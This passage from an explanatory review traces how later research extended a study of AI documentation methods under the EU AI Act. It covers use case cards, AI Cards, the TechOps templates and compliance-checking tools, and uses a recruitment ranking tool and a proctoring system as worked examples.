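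The software firm would have to find the relevant passages in each document and combine them into one file, and it would still get no presumption of conformity. These standards might also help less with the writing than the firm hopes, because many of them cover how a company manages a process rather than how it should describe a product.

Buscemi and colleagues list model cards and datasheets under transparency, where they cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but not among the sources for technical documentation. An assessor using this mapping would therefore treat a model card as evidence of transparency and look elsewhere for most of the evidence that Annex IV requires.

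Ten standards are a heavy burden for a small company. The simplified form for smaller firms, which notified bodies must accept, should bring some relief. The European Commission has to draw up the form but does not appear to have published it yet, so a small provider starting now has to work from the full list in Annex IV.

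## How later research used and extended the article

At least four later studies cite the article, but only one makes much use of its results. Golpayegani and colleagues drew on its 20 information elements and its comparison of six methods when they designed a new method, AI Cards. The other three cite it once each. The most recent study to cite it is *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), which provides documentation templates for the EU AI Act.

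| Study | Gap it addresses | What it took from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Micheli and colleagues | Whole AI systems | An account of the Act's documentation requirements |
| Hupont and colleagues, *Use case cards* | Intended purpose | The point that most documentation is for technical readers |
| Golpayegani and colleagues, *AI Cards* | Risk management | The 20 elements, the coverage results and the finding that existing methods treat risks vaguely |
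| Lucaj and colleagues, *TechOps* | The system's whole life | A mention as a study of what providers need to document |

All of these papers except *TechOps* share at least one author with the article. Its influence has therefore come mostly through its own authors, who kept working on the gaps they had found.

### Whole systems

Four of the article's five authors published a much wider comparison in October 2023. Micheli and colleagues collected all 1,858 records up to October 2022 that Google Scholar listed as citing one of six influential documentation methods, and added 379 sources that the six original papers cite. They screened the titles and abstracts of all 2,237, read 87 closely and identified 36 distinct methods. They excluded software that only automates an existing method, and work mainly about file formats, because neither is primarily about what to document.

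Of the 36 methods, 18 cover only data, 14 cover data and models, and 4 cover only models. Micheli and colleagues label the group of 14 "AI system", though a system like our ranking tool includes more than its data and model. They concluded that most methods leave out important aspects of the system as a whole, such as the oversight mechanisms available to users, the hardware and software architecture, and the context of use.

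Of the 36 methods, 32 include developers among their intended readers, 15 include auditors, 13 users and 12 authorities. Only 6 include the people whose data a system uses or whom its output affects, such as rejected applicants. The review found no method with an explicit focus on legal compliance, which supports the article's result with a much larger sample.

The sample is probably biased toward data methods, because four of the six papers that started the search are about documenting data. The exact share of one half therefore means little. The finding that few methods document whole systems is better supported, since ETSI later found the same weakness in a separate comparison.

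Micheli and colleagues also considered which forms would suit the Act's two documentation duties. They thought rigorous questionnaires, structured information sheets and detailed metrics could give authorities and notified bodies what they need, while shorter, more visual sheets could go into the instructions for use.

They also noticed a trend towards specialised methods. Researchers had proposed three or four new methods a year from 2018 to 2020, but 11 to 14 a year in 2021 and 2022. Many of the newer ones were for a single field, such as health, education or journalism.

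### Intended purpose

A system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk, but existing methods describe that purpose too broadly for legal use. In *Use case cards*, published in a journal in 2024, Hupont and colleagues proposed a form for documenting only the intended purpose. They based it on the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation that software engineers have used for more than 25 years to diagram how a program works and who uses it.

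A use case card has two parts, a diagram and a table. In the diagram, a rectangle marks the boundary of the system, stick figures stand for the people or other systems that interact with it, and ovals stand for its functions. Blue ovals are functions that use AI and white ones are ordinary software. The table describes one function in words. Our software firm might fill it in like this (the entries are invented):

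| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Context of use | A recruiter has advertised a vacancy and received several hundred applications |
| Scope | Orders the applications for that vacancy |
| UN Sustainable Development Goals it serves | Decent work and economic growth |
| Type of product | Other software |
| Safety component | No |
| Application area | Employment: recruitment or selection |
| Main user | The recruiter |
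| Other people involved | The applicants |
| Main course | The tool reads the applications, scores them and displays a list |
| Extensions | If the tool cannot read a scan, the recruiter reads it |
| Open issues | An employer might misuse the tool to choose whom to dismiss |

The important additions are the fields for product type, safety component and application area, which most earlier methods lacked. The firm picks the product type and application area from fixed lists that mark which entries may be high-risk under the Act. Recruitment is marked, so an inspector could see at once why the strict rules apply.

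Filling in the card can also affect a system's design. The paper's main example is a phone app that describes the surroundings, including any familiar faces, to people with impaired vision. Its developers would have to enter two application areas: social assistance, which the paper does not treat as high-risk, and remote biometric identification, which it does. A provider that wanted to avoid the high-risk rules would have to remove the face recognition.

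The researchers developed the form in a two-day workshop with two of the Commission's policy experts, three of its scientific officers and an outside specialist in UML. They then showed three completed cards to 11 people who worked on EU digital policy, 7 of them with a technical background. On a scale from 1 to 5, the participants rated the cards an average of 4.09 for ease of understanding, 4.18 for how well they related to the Act and 3.82 for providing the information needed to assess the risk level. Five participants thought an important field was missing. Some who knew little UML confused the system with its individual functions.

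The ratings are encouraging, but the evidence is limited. All the participants already had experience with the AI Act, and the survey didn't require them to fill in a card. They also gave opinions about whether a card helps to assess risk, which is easier than correctly assessing the risk of an unfamiliar system. Hupont and her co-authors planned a further round with providers and users. They also stressed that a use case is only a small part of the technical documentation, so a completed card would not cover most of what Annex IV requires.

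*Merging (EU)-Regulation and Model Reporting* has a similar aim but covers more, with separate cards for the use case, the data, the model and its deployment. It responded to EU rules that were still being prepared. Golpayegani and colleagues probably overlooked this paper when, in 2024, they described Use Case Cards as the only method designed for the AI Act from the start.

### Risk management

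The article had found that existing methods gave little coverage to risk management. Golpayegani and colleagues argued that the article's own 20-element checklist was also incomplete on this subject. They said that neither it nor Golpayegani's earlier list of 50 elements fully covered what Article 11, Annex IV and Article 9 together require. Hupont was a co-author, so she and Golpayegani were both criticising their own earlier work.

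It is a fair one. Annex IV deals with the risk management system in a single short point that refers to Article 9, and a checklist based on the annex can easily reduce it to one item. To break it down further, the researchers went through two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management. They noted what an organisation would need to document for each activity and sorted the results into four groups:

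- the context, including the system's intended purpose and the organisation's role
- the risk management system itself, including policies, responsibilities and resources
- the process before, during and after the system's operation
- the results, including each risk's likelihood, severity, sources and consequences.

Under the older checklist, our firm might have written that its tool can rank people too low if they have taken career breaks. With these additions, the firm would also record how likely and serious this is, who has to reduce the risk, and what happened when they tried.

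The additions are provisional. A JRC report had already found both standards insufficient for the Act, partly because ISO/IEC 23894 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, without relating it to harm to individuals. Golpayegani and colleagues knew this and expected to revise the list once there was a harmonised standard on AI risk management.

#### The card and its machine-readable version

An AI Card is a visual summary for readers who may not be technical. It has nine sections:

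1. General information, such as the version, the provider and the main AI techniques.
2. Intended use, broken down into the field, the purpose, the AI capability, the deployer and the people subject to the output.
3. Key components, with links to their own documentation, such as model cards and datasheets.
4. Data processing, including whether the system uses personal data.
5. Human involvement. This covers whether users and affected people know about the system, and whether they can challenge, correct or reverse its output.
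6. Risk profile, with the likelihood and severity of risks, what remains of them after safeguards, and the kinds of safeguard in place.
7. Quality, shown as a chart of properties such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
8. Changes that the provider has planned in advance.
9. Regulations, standards and codes of conduct that the provider follows.

The fifth section is especially useful for a recruitment tool because it would show whether applicants know that software ranks them and whether they can contest the result. But the card deliberately leaves out organisational processes and data and model details, so a provider could not submit it as the technical documentation. Its short risk profile alone would also not address the researchers' criticism of the earlier lists.

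Much of the missing detail can go into a second, machine-readable version. To support this, the researchers extended an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms and the relations between them. A risk, its cause, its consequence and the measure against it become linked entries that software can search. An authority with these files for every recruitment tool could search for tools whose files list discrimination as a possible impact but include no measure against it. The provider could also replace one outdated safeguard without rewriting the whole document, and software could apply rules to suggest whether a system is high-risk.

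This would save inspectors a lot of time, but a search can only confirm that the provider has entered a safeguard, not that it works.

#### The student proctoring example

The researchers tested the format on Proctify, an invented system that watches students through a webcam during online exams. It works out head position, gaze direction and the location of facial features. A second model uses this information to classify the student's behaviour as suspicious or not. If it is suspicious, an alarm alerts a human instructor, who decides what to do.

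The imaginary provider identified several risks. Proctify might be less accurate for students with darker skin, raise more false alarms for students with glasses, and make more mistakes about students whose health conditions or disabilities affect their facial behaviour. Instructors might also trust the alarms too much. The safeguards include representative data, frequent accuracy tests, expert human supervisors and a clear procedure for alarms.

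The example shows that describing the model alone would not be enough, because the danger of trusting alarms too much depends on the instructors and the surrounding procedure. However, the researchers wrote both the system and its documentation, so the exercise could not show how well the format works when records are missing or a supplier does not cooperate.

#### The survey

Golpayegani and colleagues presented AI Cards to 23 master's students in data protection and law at Dublin City University, about 30% of whom held notable positions in public bodies, companies or non-profit organisations. The cards scored an average of 66.30 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. The students thought the parts fitted together well (4.22 out of 5) and that people would want to use the cards often (4.21). But they tended to agree that users would need technical support (3.35) and would have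 to learn a lot first (3.30).

All 23 respondents saw some value in the cards for communicating with developers and authorities, but 4 saw none for communicating with the public. The additions that students suggested included the system's limitations and more information about tests. The omission of limitations is striking, since both the Annex IV documentation and the instructions for use have to cover them. The survey, like the one on use case cards, measured the impressions of people who had not written the documentation. A second phase with policymakers and industry was under way when the paper came out.

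### The system's whole life

Lucaj and colleagues cite the article together with *AI Cards* as studies that identified the information providers need to document. They then argue that Use Case Cards and AI Cards lack the detail to describe a system's design, development, deployment and monitoring after sale. This is true, though a little unfair, since one was meant to document use cases and the other to summarise. A provider still needs the detail from somewhere, and *TechOps* offers it in three open-source templates:

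| Template | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Data | Origin, collection, cleaning, labelling, known biases, security, access and deletion |
| Model | Purpose, unsuitable uses, architecture, training, test results, bias and methods of explaining output |
| Application | Risk classification, deployment, human oversight, risk management, incidents, cybersecurity and monitoring |

The application template covers much of what the six methods in the article did not cover, including risk management under Article 9 and monitoring after sale. It refers to the other two templates instead of repeating them, so the team that built our ranking model could maintain its own document, and the people responsible for the finished tool could link to it.

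Lucaj and colleagues treat each version of a document as fixed once it is finished, which is an advantage over a single card that someone keeps overwriting. If an applicant complained about a ranking from the previous spring, for example, the firm could look up the documentation for the version in use at the time.

#### How the researchers tested the templates

They filled in one template for each of three real cases. The data template describes a collection of skin-tone labels that an online retailer used to check whether its clothing-size recommendations were fair. Readers can easily see that most of the customers in the collection have light skin, so a system that relies on the data might work less well for others.

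The model template describes ALiSNet, which extracts a person's silhouette from photographs for the same retail system. ALiSNet performed well regardless of gender and skin tone, but its accuracy differed measurably by body shape. Even for the body shapes with the largest errors, the average error was smaller than that of a trained person taking measurements. The documentation still gives developers reason to test the complete system, because small errors can grow as they pass through its other parts.

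The application template describes a system that uses video and sensors to detect danger on construction sites, such as workers without protective equipment. The paper presents only this one of its three cases as high-risk, and describes its results in much less detail than those of the other two. The examples are therefore better evidence for the data and model templates, where good methods already existed, than for the application template, which was needed most.

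The researchers also interviewed 15 people, mostly researchers and developers in industry, along with two legal academics. They revised the templates three times in response to feedback. Eight participants worried about repeating information across the three documents, so the researchers colour-coded the parts of the application template that should come from the other two. Seven found the templates potentially overwhelming. Some did not understand why they should record technical settings, and others were unsure how much they could disclose without giving away trade secrets.

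Most worryingly, Lucaj and colleagues report that 13 of their 15 participants, everyone except the legal academics, lacked awareness of the Act's documentation requirements. Better templates will not help developers who do not know that the law requires documentation. The sample was small and partly recruited through participants' own contacts, so the result is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

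Some participants found *TechOps* easier to follow than older questionnaires such as datasheets. However, none of the 15 was listed as an auditor or regulator, and the paper reports no conformity assessment based on the templates, so its claim that they provide sufficient documentation for certification is untested. The researchers also concede that such thorough documentation takes a lot of time and may be hard to maintain.

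### Tools for checking documentation

Other researchers have recently looked for ways to reduce this effort. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) examined whether ChatGPT and an existing compliance tool, DoXpert, could help software developers write documentation that complies with the Act. They used the tools to find gaps in existing documents. They reasoned that smaller firms may face high costs because few developers or lawyers know both the law and the technology. This lack of combined expertise matches the confusion Lucaj and colleagues encountered in their interviews.

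*PASTA* (2026), a framework for checking AI systems against several policies at once, repeats one of the article's main criticisms, that existing templates emphasise technical capabilities over legal obligations. It also describes Compliance Cards, a machine-readable format by Marino and others. A provider enters information relevant to the Act, and an algorithm applies fixed rules to predict whether the system complies. This goes further than AI Cards, but the prediction depends on the provider's entries being accurate.

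Narrower guidance might suit our software firm better. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* offers guiding questions on legal conformity for recruitment systems that use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A recruitment firm would have less to adapt than with a template for every kind of AI. Such specialised guidance continues the trend that Micheli and colleagues noticed in 2023.
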